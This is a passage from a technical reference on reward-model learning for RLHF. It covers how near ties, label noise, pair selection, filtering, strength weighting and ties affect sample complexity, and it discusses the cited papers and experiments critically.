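Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous labels on synthetic data. Each prompt was a point with 10 coordinates between 0 and 1, and had two possible responses. One response's reward was a sine function of the transformed coordinates, ranging from −2 to 2, and the other's was the negative of that. They trained networks of depth 4 and width 64 on 16,384 pairs, with labels from the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model.

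They then corrupted between 10% and 80% of the pairs in the training and evaluation sets, replacing each pair's preference probability η with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. They left the test data clean. Corrupting more pairs led to higher regret and larger differences between repeated runs under both preference models.

This shows that ambiguous labels do harm, but it doesn't test the predicted exponent, which would require varying the number of labels. The corruption probably doesn't change the exponent. If the new η is drawn without regard to which response is better, it favours each response equally often, so a single label from such a pair is a fair coin flip. Corrupting a fraction m of the pairs is therefore the same as having annotators guess at random on that fraction, which multiplies every learnable label margin by 1 − m.

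Before corruption, about 6% of the Bradley–Terry pairs have a label margin below 0.1, and for small thresholds the share of pairs below the threshold is proportional to it, so α is 1. Corruption at any level below 100% changes the constant but leaves α at 1. By the earlier formula for random mislabelling, corrupting half the pairs quadruples the number of labels needed for a given excess pairwise error, and corrupting 80% raises it 25-fold.

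In another experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13, running each configuration 50 times. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose, but it was close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes. Developers may therefore be able to choose a workable network without knowing how smooth the reward is, even though the theorem's formulas depend on that smoothness.

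The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a square-root-logarithmic scaling law. Its theorem on noisy comparisons predicts that the law also holds for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons. In the accompanying test, 33.6% of 300,000 Bradley–Terry labels differed from their noiseless counterparts, which implies an accuracy ceiling of about 66.4%. If the reward gaps were normally distributed, about a third of the pairs would have a label margin below 0.1. The results still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely. The runs with and without noise used the same initial models and the same sequence of comparisons, so differences in data selection cannot explain the result.

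### Small gaps and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound that applies to any class of bounded score functions containing the true one, and requires no margin condition. For every threshold k above 0,

share of pairs ordered correctly ≥ (share with |Δ| ≥ k) − D·V/(k²·λ).

Here V measures the complexity of the class and shrinks as the number of labels grows, λ is the connectivity of the comparisons, and D is a constant. A model can misorder a pair only if the true gap is below k or the error in the gap is at least k. The first term accounts for pairs with a true gap below k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of at least k is at most the mean squared error divided by k², and the mean squared error is at most a constant times V/λ.

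Lowering k reduces the number of pairs with gaps below it but increases the error term. The bound holds for whichever k gives the best result.

For typical classes with a fixed number of parameters, V falls as n^(−1/2), because Pukdee and colleagues also use a bound that holds uniformly over the class. If α is 1, the best k and the guaranteed misordering rate both fall as n^(−1/6), so halving the guaranteed rate takes 64 times as many labels. Combining their squared-error bound with the earlier conversion gives n^(−1/3) for the excess pairwise error. A squared error of order 1/n would double both exponents.

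The bound is also loose because it allows the largest errors to fall on the smallest gaps. In the earlier example with 100 features and 100,000 labels, the mean squared error in the gap is 0.0049. Markov's inequality with the best k, about 0.23, guarantees that a model with this error orders at least 73% of pairs correctly, while the linear model in the example orders 97.8% correctly.

#### What connectivity measures

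Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity λ as the smallest value of a ratio computed for any two score functions in the class. The numerator uses the gap each function gives between the scores of the two responses in a training pair, and is the average squared difference between the two functions' gaps. The denominator is the variance, over the test responses, of the difference between the two functions' scores. If two functions give nearly the same gaps on the training pairs but the difference between their scores varies widely across the test responses, λ is small, and the labels cannot reliably distinguish the functions.

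When each response on a fixed list has its own score, λ depends only on which responses annotators compare. With 16 responses, λ is 52 times as large when annotators compare all pairs equally often as when they compare each response only with its neighbours in a chain. In a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last responses is the sum of 15 separate estimates, so their errors add up.

Luo and colleagues use the same quantity in their assumption that annotators compare all parts of the list often enough. In their example with four responses, annotators compare the first with the second and the second with the third many times, but the third with the fourth only once. Connectivity then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. More labels on the first three responses cannot determine the score of the fourth, however clear the preferences are.

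#### Experiments on gaps and connectivity

In the earlier experiment with evenly spaced scores, a small two-layer network originally scored each response by the cosine similarity between the response's representation and the prompt's. Pukdee and colleagues replaced each prompt's scores with their ranks, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The evenly spaced scores led to better orderings even though they added some misspecification. This type of network generally cannot reproduce them because cosine similarity is symmetric, while item A's rank among item B's matches can differ from B's rank among A's.

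However, the evenly spaced scores are far from satisfying a strong Massart condition. Their smallest gap, 0.125, gives a label margin of only 0.03. Of the 120 pairs of different items for each prompt, 42 (35%) have a label margin below 0.1. Respacing the scores can also change the typical gap, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fewer near ties from that of stronger preferences overall.

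Pukdee and colleagues varied connectivity without changing the scores by drawing the rejected responses with probability proportional to e^(c·score), with c between −16 and 16. A strongly negative c yields mostly low-scoring rejected responses, and a strongly positive c mostly high-scoring ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, which they attribute to the fact that λ depends on the two functions that are hardest to distinguish, even if neither resembles the true score.

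### Choosing which cases to label

The theorems above assume that the learner does not choose which cases a person labels. If it can choose, clear preferences can have a stronger effect. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, study an agent that first explores an environment without reward and then asks a human teacher about some of the situations it recorded. The teacher labels a single action in each situation as good or bad, and the true reward is 1 if the probability of a "good" label exceeds 1/2.

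Under the Massart condition, every such probability is more than h away from 1/2. The learner selects cases one after another, each time picking the one on which two candidate models of the teacher can disagree most while nearly agreeing on the cases already selected. This choice does not depend on any answers, so the teacher can label the whole batch at once. Kong and Yang prove that, with high probability, the learner then infers the correct reward for every recorded case. The number of labels is of order

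D_F²/h²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where D_F measures the complexity of the class of teacher models and is at most of order d for linear and logistic models with d features. For a task of H steps, the total is H times as large.

This formula does not depend on the desired accuracy of the agent's final policy. Once the learner has the right reward for every recorded case, a more accurate policy requires more exploration but no more labels. But when cases are selected at random, the Massart condition gives an error of order d/(nh), so halving the error still takes twice as many labels.

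The active guarantee pays for this with a d² in place of d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs fewer labels than the passive bound only when the target error is below h/d. For h = 0.1 and 100 features, that is 0.1 percentage points. For 4,096 features, it is about 0.002 points. (The comparison is rough, because the active guarantee covers every recorded case and the passive one covers only the average.)

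The learner does not need to know h in advance. Kong and Yang's algorithm starts with a large guess for h and halves it until all estimated probabilities are far enough from 1/2, which increases the number of labels needed by only a logarithmic factor.

In simulations, the active method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while passive learning needed about 200. With the number of labels fixed, the average error was 0.05 at h = 0.02, 0.02 at h = 0.05, and 0.005 at h = 0.1. The simulated teachers satisfied the Massart condition by design, so these results show how much clear answers help but are not evidence that people give them.

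#### Near ties in the active guarantee

The guarantee is much weaker under the Tsybakov condition, which Kong and Yang state for exponents α up to 1. They choose a threshold so low that fewer than about one in K cases lies below it, where K is the number of recorded episodes, and then treat that threshold as h. For a policy within ε of the best, K grows as 1/ε², so the threshold shrinks as ε^(2/α) and the number of labels grows as

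ε^(−4/α).

Under the bound with α = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as many labels. In passive classification, it takes 4 times as many at the slow rate and 2.8 times as many at the rate guaranteed for α = 1. The two settings measure different errors, but the comparison suggests that the bound reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. For large K, the bound also requires more labels than there are recorded cases, so the teacher would have to judge some cases repeatedly, with independent errors each time.

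Their version of the Tsybakov condition is also stricter than usual because it must hold for every policy the agent might follow. If some policy is certain to reach a particular case at a given step, that is the policy's only case at that step, so the condition requires its margin to be above a fixed limit. This amounts to the Massart condition.

The theorem covers judgments of single cases, but one could apply its argument to preferences by treating each pair of responses as a case. The probability of a "good" label then becomes η, and h becomes the smallest label margin in the pool. For pairs sampled from one model, that margin shrinks as the pool grows. If reward gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the smallest of 10,000 label margins is typically about 0.00003, and 1/h² is about a billion. A learner that must order every pair correctly uses most of its labels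 on the pairs where a mistake matters least.

### Fast rates from KL regularisation

The usual RLHF objective penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that this objective allows fast rates without any margin condition.

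The reason lies in how the trained model responds to a small error in the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the highest reward, so a tiny error can replace one response by another. With the penalty, the best policy picks each response with probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) · e^(reward/τ).

A small error in the reward then changes the probabilities only slightly. Near the maximum, the objective is flat to first order, so the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that change. Zhao and colleagues show that the loss is at most 1/τ times an average squared error in the reward. If that squared error falls as 1/n, so does the loss.

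Suppose a starting model gives two responses equal probability, the true reward gap is 0.05, and the reward model estimates it as slightly below zero. Without a penalty, the policy picks the worse response and loses 0.05. With a penalty of weight τ = 0.1, the best policy would pick the better response 62% of the time, and the policy trained on the estimated rewards picks it about half the time. The loss in the regularised objective is 0.0031. If the true gap and the error are both half as large, the unregularised loss falls by half, to 0.025, but the regularised loss falls to about a quarter, 0.0008.

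Near ties therefore don't prevent this fast rate. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model, a small error e in their reward gap causes a loss of about e²/(8τ) at a tie, and less when one response is much better.

#### Two rounds of comparisons

The method that Zhao and colleagues analyse collects preferences twice. In the first round, annotators compare responses from the starting model, and the developer fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and trains an intermediate policy. In the second round, they compare responses from that policy, and the developer fits the final reward model to both sets of labels. For a target loss of ε, the two rounds need numbers of labels of order

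first round: (D²/τ²)·e^B·log N_R,

second round: (1/(τε))·e^B·log N_R.

In these formulas, B is an upper limit on the reward, and N_R is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class closely. D² measures how well responses from the starting model reveal errors on all other responses. It must be finite, and for linear rewards with d features it can be of order d if the starting model covers the features well. For a class of fixed complexity, only the size of the second round grows in proportion to 1/ε.

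The first round makes the intermediate policy accurate enough that its responses resemble those of the best regularised policy. The second round can therefore measure the reward on the kinds of responses that the best policy produces. As a result, coverage adds a fixed number of initial samples and does not multiply the 1/ε term. The factor e^B makes the bound grow exponentially with the size of the reward gaps, as also happens in the bounds for logistic regression.

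They also prove a lower bound for this problem. For small ε and τ below 1/4, some problems require a number of labels of at least the order of the smaller of

log N_R/(τε) and log N_R/ε².

The two are equal when ε = τ. If τ is 0.01, reducing the target loss from 0.002 to 0.001 doubles the lower bound with the penalty, compared with a fourfold increase without it. When τ is smaller, the target loss must be smaller before the faster rate applies, and without a penalty the faster rate never applies.

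The result assumes that the class contains the true reward, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the developer can compute the best regularised policy for any reward model. Its guarantee applies to the regularised objective. A reward model that does well by this measure may still misorder many near ties, and the same guarantee does not cover using the model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses.

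The 1/ε rate also requires the complexity term log N_R to grow slowly as ε shrinks. For a linear model, log N_R is of order d·log(1/ε), which changes the rate only by a logarithmic factor. For the class of all functions of 10 inputs with smoothness β = 2, log N_R grows as ε^(−5), and the second round needs on the order of ε^(−6) labels. Halving the loss would then take 64 times as many labels, and the slower rate would come from the complexity of the function class rather than from a margin condition.

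## How choosing or discarding pairs changes the noise condition

Developers rarely train on a random sample of response pairs. They may choose pairs before annotators see them, for example by picking responses that seem to differ in quality, or discard pairs afterwards because the annotators disagreed. Selection before labelling leaves each pair's preference probability η as it was and changes only how often pairs with small label margins appear. Selection on the labels also changes the labels, because the votes that survive the filter are no longer random draws with probability η. (Calculations below that name no source are derivations made for this reference, not published results.)

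### The best and worst of N responses

Suppose a developer samples N responses to a prompt and sends annotators only the two with the highest and lowest true reward. The gap between them in quantile units is the share of the model's possible responses whose reward lies between the two. This gap is at most t with probability

N·t^(N−1) − (N−1)·t^N.

At t = 0.1, the probability is 19% for N = 2 (an ordinary random pair), 2.8% for N = 3 and 0.37% for N = 4. The gap between the best and worst responses is small only if all N fall within the same narrow range, and each response after the first does so with a probability of order t. The exponent α therefore rises from 1 to N − 1, provided the density of rewards is bounded. For N = 4, the guaranteed rate for empirical risk minimisation on the selected pairs improves from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5). The Massart condition still fails, because all N responses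 can be almost equally good.

In the table, rewards are normally distributed and random pairs have a reward gap with a standard deviation of 1.

| Pair sent to annotators | α | Label margin below 0.1 | Label margin below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1 | 31% | 3.2% |
| Best and worst of 3, by true reward | 2 | 8.7% | 0.09% |
| Best and worst of 4, by true reward | 3 | 2.3% | 0.002% |
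| Best and worst of 4, by a score with correlation 0.8 to the true reward | 1 | 15% | 1.4% |

Pairing the best response with a randomly chosen other response helps much less. The random response is the runner-up with probability 1/(N − 1), and the top two can be arbitrarily close, so α stays at 1. For N = 4, the gap in quantile units is at most 0.1 with probability 13%, and the probability never falls below 10% however large N is.

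### Selection with imperfect scores

Developers do not know the true rewards, or they would not need labels. They select pairs using an existing reward model, a language model judge or a quick human choice, all of which make errors.

The last row of the table shows the effect of errors in the score. Two responses can have very different scores but the same true reward if the score overrates one and underrates the other. When such errors can be large enough to cancel any difference in score, the true reward gap again has a positive density at zero, and α returns to 1. Selection still makes near ties at a threshold of 0.1 half as common as they are among random pairs. But reducing the threshold tenfold now cuts their share by a factor of about 10, compared with about 1,000 if the score had no errors.

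Errors with a known limit would be less harmful. If no score is off by more than 0.25, and the developer discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 1, every remaining pair has a true gap of at least 0.5 and a label margin of at least 0.12, so the Massart condition holds. Reward models have no such limit on their errors, which are often systematic. If the scores overrate long responses, annotators will receive many pairs in which the long response scores much higher but isn't much better.

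### What Best-of-N data teach a reward model

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way of combining selection and labelling. A developer draws N responses from a language model, an oracle picks the best as the chosen response, and another response becomes the rejected one. The oracle always knows the true order, so the analysis leaves out human noise.

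Their cleanest case draws the rejected response separately from the same language model. This response is sometimes better than the chosen one, so the recorded preferences are random even though the oracle makes no mistakes. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly. The reward it recovers is the logarithm of how often a response wins the best-of-N selection relative to how often the language model produces it. If each individual response is rare, this is approximately

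(N − 1)·log F + constant,

where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the given one.

The recovered reward puts all responses in the true order, but the size of the gaps depends on N. When a response at the 90th percentile is compared with one at the 60th, the recorded η is 0.60 for N = 2, 0.77 for N = 4 and 0.998 for N = 16, even though people's preference between the two is the same in all three cases. The share of pairs recorded as near ties at a threshold of 0.1 falls from 41% for N = 2 to 18% for N = 4 and 4.6% for N = 16. However, α is 1 throughout, because the density of the recovered gap at zero shrinks but stays positive.

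Developers more often take the rejected response from the same N candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. Every label then favours the better response, so the recorded data contain no near ties, however small the true gaps are. No Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce unanimous labels, so unless the rewards are bounded, training can always reduce the log loss by widening the gaps. For a convex class of bounded reward functions, Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted gaps approach those in the corresponding case where the rejected response is drawn separately. The mean squared difference is at most of order 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is chosen at random and shrinks exponentially in N when it is the worst candidate.

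#### Wider margins and fewer kinds of comparison

A larger N widens the gaps roughly in proportion to N, but it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer responses. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, almost every comparison includes one of the very best responses once N is large. If the rejected response is the worst of N, almost every comparison is between one of the best and one of the worst, and the labels give little information about the responses in between. This concentration lowers connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons determine the scores of all responses.

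The paper describes connectivity as exponentially small in N, but its theorem does not establish this when the rejected response is drawn at random. The lower bound falls exponentially, while the upper bound includes a term that does not depend on N. On a fixed list of responses, each response is still paired with the best one as often as the language model generates it, so connectivity levels off above zero. Connectivity does become exponentially small when the rejected response is the worst of N.

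In simulations with 20 random seeds, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

In an experiment on real text, the researchers saw the first half of this pattern but not the second. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the oracle. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. With many pairs, different values of N gave similar accuracy, and N = 2 never overtook the others. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs do not cover all responses evenly.

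Using fewer pairs does not necessarily reduce human work. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce because, they say, a knockout tournament finds the best of N with about log₂ N comparisons. But log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament needs N − 1 comparisons. Finding the best of 16 responses for 2,048 prompts takes 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as labelling 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large N saves effort only if people can pick the best of many candidates at a glance, as the paper suggests they might with images.

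Because the recovered reward depends on percentiles, a developer can also widen particular gaps by generating more responses of intermediate quality. In tests with N = 4 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, generating more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and generating more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Extra high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This technique changes the recorded gaps but does not make human annotators more certain about a given pair.

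### Keeping only unanimous labels

Discarding pairs after labelling is the other common practice. Suppose k annotators label each pair independently, and the developer keeps the pair only if all of them agree. The probability that a kept label favours the first response is

η^k / (η^k + (1 − η)^k).

The odds for a kept label are the original odds raised to the power k, so the log-odds are k times as large. For k = 3, an η of 0.60 becomes 0.77. If the original votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the kept labels do too, with every reward gap multiplied by k.

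Keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree removes near ties more often than other pairs. The three agree 25% of the time on an exact tie and 86% of the time on a pair with η = 0.95. But the filter still keeps some pairs near η = 1/2, so α stays at 1. If reward gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the filter keeps 38% of all pairs. With fresh votes, 22% of the kept pairs would have a label margin below 0.1, compared with 31% of pairs before filtering. The share is only 7% when the margin is calculated from the filtered labels.

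The filtered labels therefore make people look more certain than they are. A model that orders every pair correctly would match 88% of the unanimous verdicts, but new annotators judging the same pairs would agree with it only about 71% of the time, compared with 67.5% on an unfiltered sample. Training with the log loss on the unanimous labels also triples the fitted reward gaps, which has the same effect in RLHF as cutting the drift penalty to a third.

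Majority voting keeps every pair but stretches the reward gaps unevenly. With three votes, very large gaps nearly double while small ones grow by only half, so the labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For near ties, majority voting and unanimity with three votes each retain about 75% of the information in the separate votes. With five votes, majority voting retains 70% and unanimity only 31%. Training on the individual votes, or on the vote share, retains all of it.

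Selecting on labels raised measured agreement in a large published dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-option scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments on each pair, removed the 10% of pairs where even these were widely spread, and then removed a further 22% whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third.

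Much of the increase would occur even without reliable annotators, although Wang and colleagues interpret the final figure as a sign of reliable data. If five people guessed at random between two options, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker with six options and fewer annotators, but the raw kappa of 0.489 is still the better guide to how much a new annotator would agree.

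### Clean training pairs and ordinary test pairs

A noise condition describes a distribution of pairs. If a developer trains only on pairs with a label margin above 0.1, the Massart condition holds for the training data, but the reward model must still order unselected pairs.

A general classification theorem guarantees little about the discarded near ties, because it allows rules that order near ties independently of clear pairs. If gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, such a rule could order every training pair correctly and reverse all the near ties, which are 31% of ordinary pairs. Its excess pairwise error would be zero on the selected distribution and 3.1 percentage points on the ordinary one.

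Removing near ties can make a reward model worse, even though clear pairs help it order unclear ones. In the earlier example, a correct linear Bradley–Terry model with 100 features and 10,000 labels misorders 7.0% of pairs. Dropping every pair with a label margin below 0.1 removes 31% of the labels but 38% of the information about the direction of the weights. The misordering rate rises to about 8.9%, and the excess pairwise error rises from 0.48 to 0.77 points. If the developer instead identifies the near ties in advance and collects all 10,000 labels on clearer pairs, the misordering rate is 7.3%, still slightly above the original 7.0%.

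These figures assume that the model is correct and the labels are drawn from η. Dropping near ties can help when those assumptions fail, for instance if annotators who see no difference tend to pick the longer response. The model would then learn from the near ties a preference for length that people do not have. Which effect is larger in real data is an empirical question.

### Giving strong preferences more weight

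Some developers discard weak preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3 but used only the top two in post-training. Developers can instead keep the weak preferences and give them less influence.

Wang and colleagues compared three losses on 6,766 training pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. The first was the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second was the margin loss from Llama 2, with a margin of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the stated strength of the preference. The third, which they call Scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplied the loss on each pair by that number, so a "much better" pair had three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both directly and starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy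 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

| Loss | Trained directly | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did best both times, beating the ordinary one by about a point. The evidence is modest, because the researchers chose the learning rate and stopping point by RewardBench score, and a score of 92% on that many comparisons has a standard error of about half a point. They suggest that the margin loss does less well because it can heavily penalise correct predictions. If the model scores a "much better" response only 1 unit higher than its rival, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

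They also tested part of their filtering. Restoring the 10% of pairs with widely spread judgments lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using all the judgments on each pair instead of the three most similar lowered it further to 92.3%. Widely spread judgments can reflect strong opposing preferences, and none of the runs restored the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. The experiment therefore supports removing contested pairs but provides little evidence about pairs that everyone finds close.

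Weighting by strength can also change which response wins. Suppose 60% of annotators find response A slightly better and 40% find B much better. If the scaled loss uses their individual votes, A gets a total weight of 0.6 and B gets 1.2, so the reward model learns to prefer B. A developer may want that result because it accounts for how much people care, but it is a misordering under the majority definition. HelpSteer2-Preference avoids the most extreme conflicts by removing pairs with widely spread judgments.

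#### Ranking pairs by agreement

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths. It sorts a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order in its reward gaps. The method places an added item with a fixed gap of zero last, which pushes the model to score each preferred response above the rejected one. With one comparison in a group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. A pair with a weak preference still contributes its label, but the model learns to give it a smaller gap than the stronger pairs in its group.

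They tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair, using 30 random seeds. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary loss, and matched the ordinary loss's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by annotators' stated strength gained 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking by response time performed poorly, possibly because annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions.

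Even random strength rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's test pairs compared with the main baseline, so part of the gain there comes from the ranking loss preventing overfitting. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the gain on that benchmark is stronger evidence for the value of agreement. Measuring agreement is expensive, and a developer with a fixed budget could instead buy single labels on four times as many pairs. The experiment does not compare these two options. The method also discards pairs that annotators call tied, so the results show the benefit of distinguishing weak preferences from strong ones, but not whether it is better to remove or keep ties.

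#### Numerical strength ratings

Strength ratings could be most useful for pairs with large gaps, where a single choice gives little information about the size of the gap. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In the standard guarantee for DPO, the number of labels needed grows as e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 9 million when R = 4. The paper proves that accurate ratings of the gap between two responses remove the exponential factor, and that the guarantee tolerates some error in the ratings. The result is about the quality of the trained language model and does not give a rate for ordering pairs.

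### Ties as training data

Pairs labeled "about equal" can still help train a reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains two classical extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that assign a probability to ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, a preference is likely only when the reward gap exceeds a threshold. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. Both models make ties most likely when the reward gap is small, so training on a tie teaches the reward model to give the two responses similar scores.

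Liu, Pan and colleagues use a simpler approach. They convert each annotator's answer to a number, such as 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse", and train on it as though it were a vote share. Assuming that these numbers average to η over all annotators, they prove that finer scales reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise.

Allowing annotators to answer "same" helps most with near ties. In the earlier example of a pair with η = 0.52, it took about 620 forced choices to bring the standard error down to the label margin. If 96% of annotators answer "same", counted as 1/2, and 4% answer "better", the average is still 0.52, but the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0096, and 24 answers are enough. This is the best case, since annotators who see no difference but still choose a side at random would satisfy the same assumption without reducing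 the number of answers needed.

The researchers simulated the labels. They used a strong reward model to estimate η for each pair, then drew labels from η on several scales, with five training runs for each scale. On RewardBench, Llama-3.2-1B reached 76.7% with two-way labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with η itself. Gemma-2-2B rose from 82.4% with two-way labels to 85.8% with three levels. On test pairs from the training dataset, the differences were at most about half a point, similar to the variation between runs.

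A second experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

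Replacing up to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties did not lower average accuracy on the same dataset. It usually raised accuracy by about a point, although some of these gains were within the variation between runs. Results on RewardBench were mixed. If every pair is labeled a tie, the model can satisfy all the labels by giving every response the same reward.

The effect on predicted probabilities was much larger. With no ties, Gemma's log loss against the simulated values of η was 6.48, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. With 25% ties, it was 0.60. The ties limited the model's reward gaps, which clear preferences alone did not do. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which near ties are more useful for estimating reward sizes than for improving measured accuracy.

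Whether ties help also depends on the loss. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a version of DPO on the Rao–Kupper model and compared it with ordinary DPO, which has to treat one of two tied responses as preferred. They trained Mistral-7B with each method and measured how often it ranked the preferred response higher. The datasets were UltraFeedback, where ties are responses that GPT-4 scored equally, and Chatarena, which has human labels.

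| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Tie-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatarena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatarena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Including ties in the training data lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy by more than a point on both datasets. The tie-aware version lost 0.8 points on UltraFeedback but gained 1.7 on Chatarena, where people had declared the ties. None of these changes is conclusive alone, because accuracy measured on 1,500 pairs, the size of the main UltraFeedback test set, has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The experiments trained language models directly on preferences, but Guo and colleagues note that the same tie-aware loss could train a separate reward model.

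## What a few votes per pair can reveal about near ties

Most preference datasets have between one and five labels per pair. With one label per pair, the labels alone give no information about label margins, because a single vote looks the same whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. (A model's test accuracy gives a little: if it matches 70% of fresh labels, the accuracy ceiling must be at least 70%.) Repeated votes are more informative, but a handful per pair still fits very different shares of near ties. (Calculations below that name no source follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

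### What an agreement rate determines

Suppose two annotators, drawn at random, judge the same pair independently. Both prefer the first response with probability η² and both prefer the second with probability (1 − η)². These add up to 1/2 + 2(η − 1/2)², so over a whole set of pairs

agreement rate = 1/2 + 2 × (average squared label margin).

An agreement rate therefore fixes one average. If annotators agree 73% of the time, the average squared margin is 0.115, and at least three very different datasets fit:

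| Preferences | Accuracy ceiling | Pairs with a label margin of at most 0.1 | Four votes split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a label margin of 0.339 | 83.9% | 0 | 10.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, normal reward gaps with a standard deviation of 2.4 | 80.5% | 13% | 15.1% |
| 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% exact coin flips | 73.0% | 54% | 20.3% |

The first dataset satisfies the Massart condition with h = 0.339, and the second has α = 1. In the third, more than half of the pairs have no correct order.

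The first and third rows are the extremes for the ceiling. No label margin exceeds 1/2, so a squared margin is at most half the margin itself. The average squared margin is also at least the square of the average margin. Together these facts give

agreement rate ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √((agreement rate − 1/2)/2).

The share of near ties is even less certain. At a threshold of 0.1, 73% agreement fits any share from 0 to 56%.

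With two votes per pair, the agreement rate narrows down the share of near ties only when it is close to 50% or 100%. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of many coins, each flipped twice. If all four outcomes are equally common, almost every coin must be nearly fair. Small departures from fairness are still hard to detect. If a tenth of pairs had a label margin of 0.05 and the rest were exact ties, two annotators would agree 50.05% of the time.

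The formula also requires two votes drawn independently from the annotator pool, so it doesn't hold for votes filtered by similarity or for an annotator's agreement with a majority that includes their own vote.

### What more votes add

With k votes on each pair, the data consist of how often the votes split k to 0, k − 1 to 1, and so on. Each frequency is an average of a polynomial in η of degree at most k. Therefore, however many pairs there are, the votes identify only the first k moments of η (the averages of η, η², up to η^k).

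The odd moments of the label margin add nothing, because the choice of which response counts as the first is arbitrary. A third vote therefore adds no new kind of information. Three annotators are unanimous with probability 1/4 plus three times the average squared margin, and two votes already determine that average. A fourth vote adds the average fourth power of the margin. The rate of 2–2 splits is then enough to distinguish the three datasets in the table, but not to determine the share of near ties. If that rate were 15.1%, as in the second row, the share of pairs with a label margin of at most 0.1 could be anywhere from 0 to 38%.

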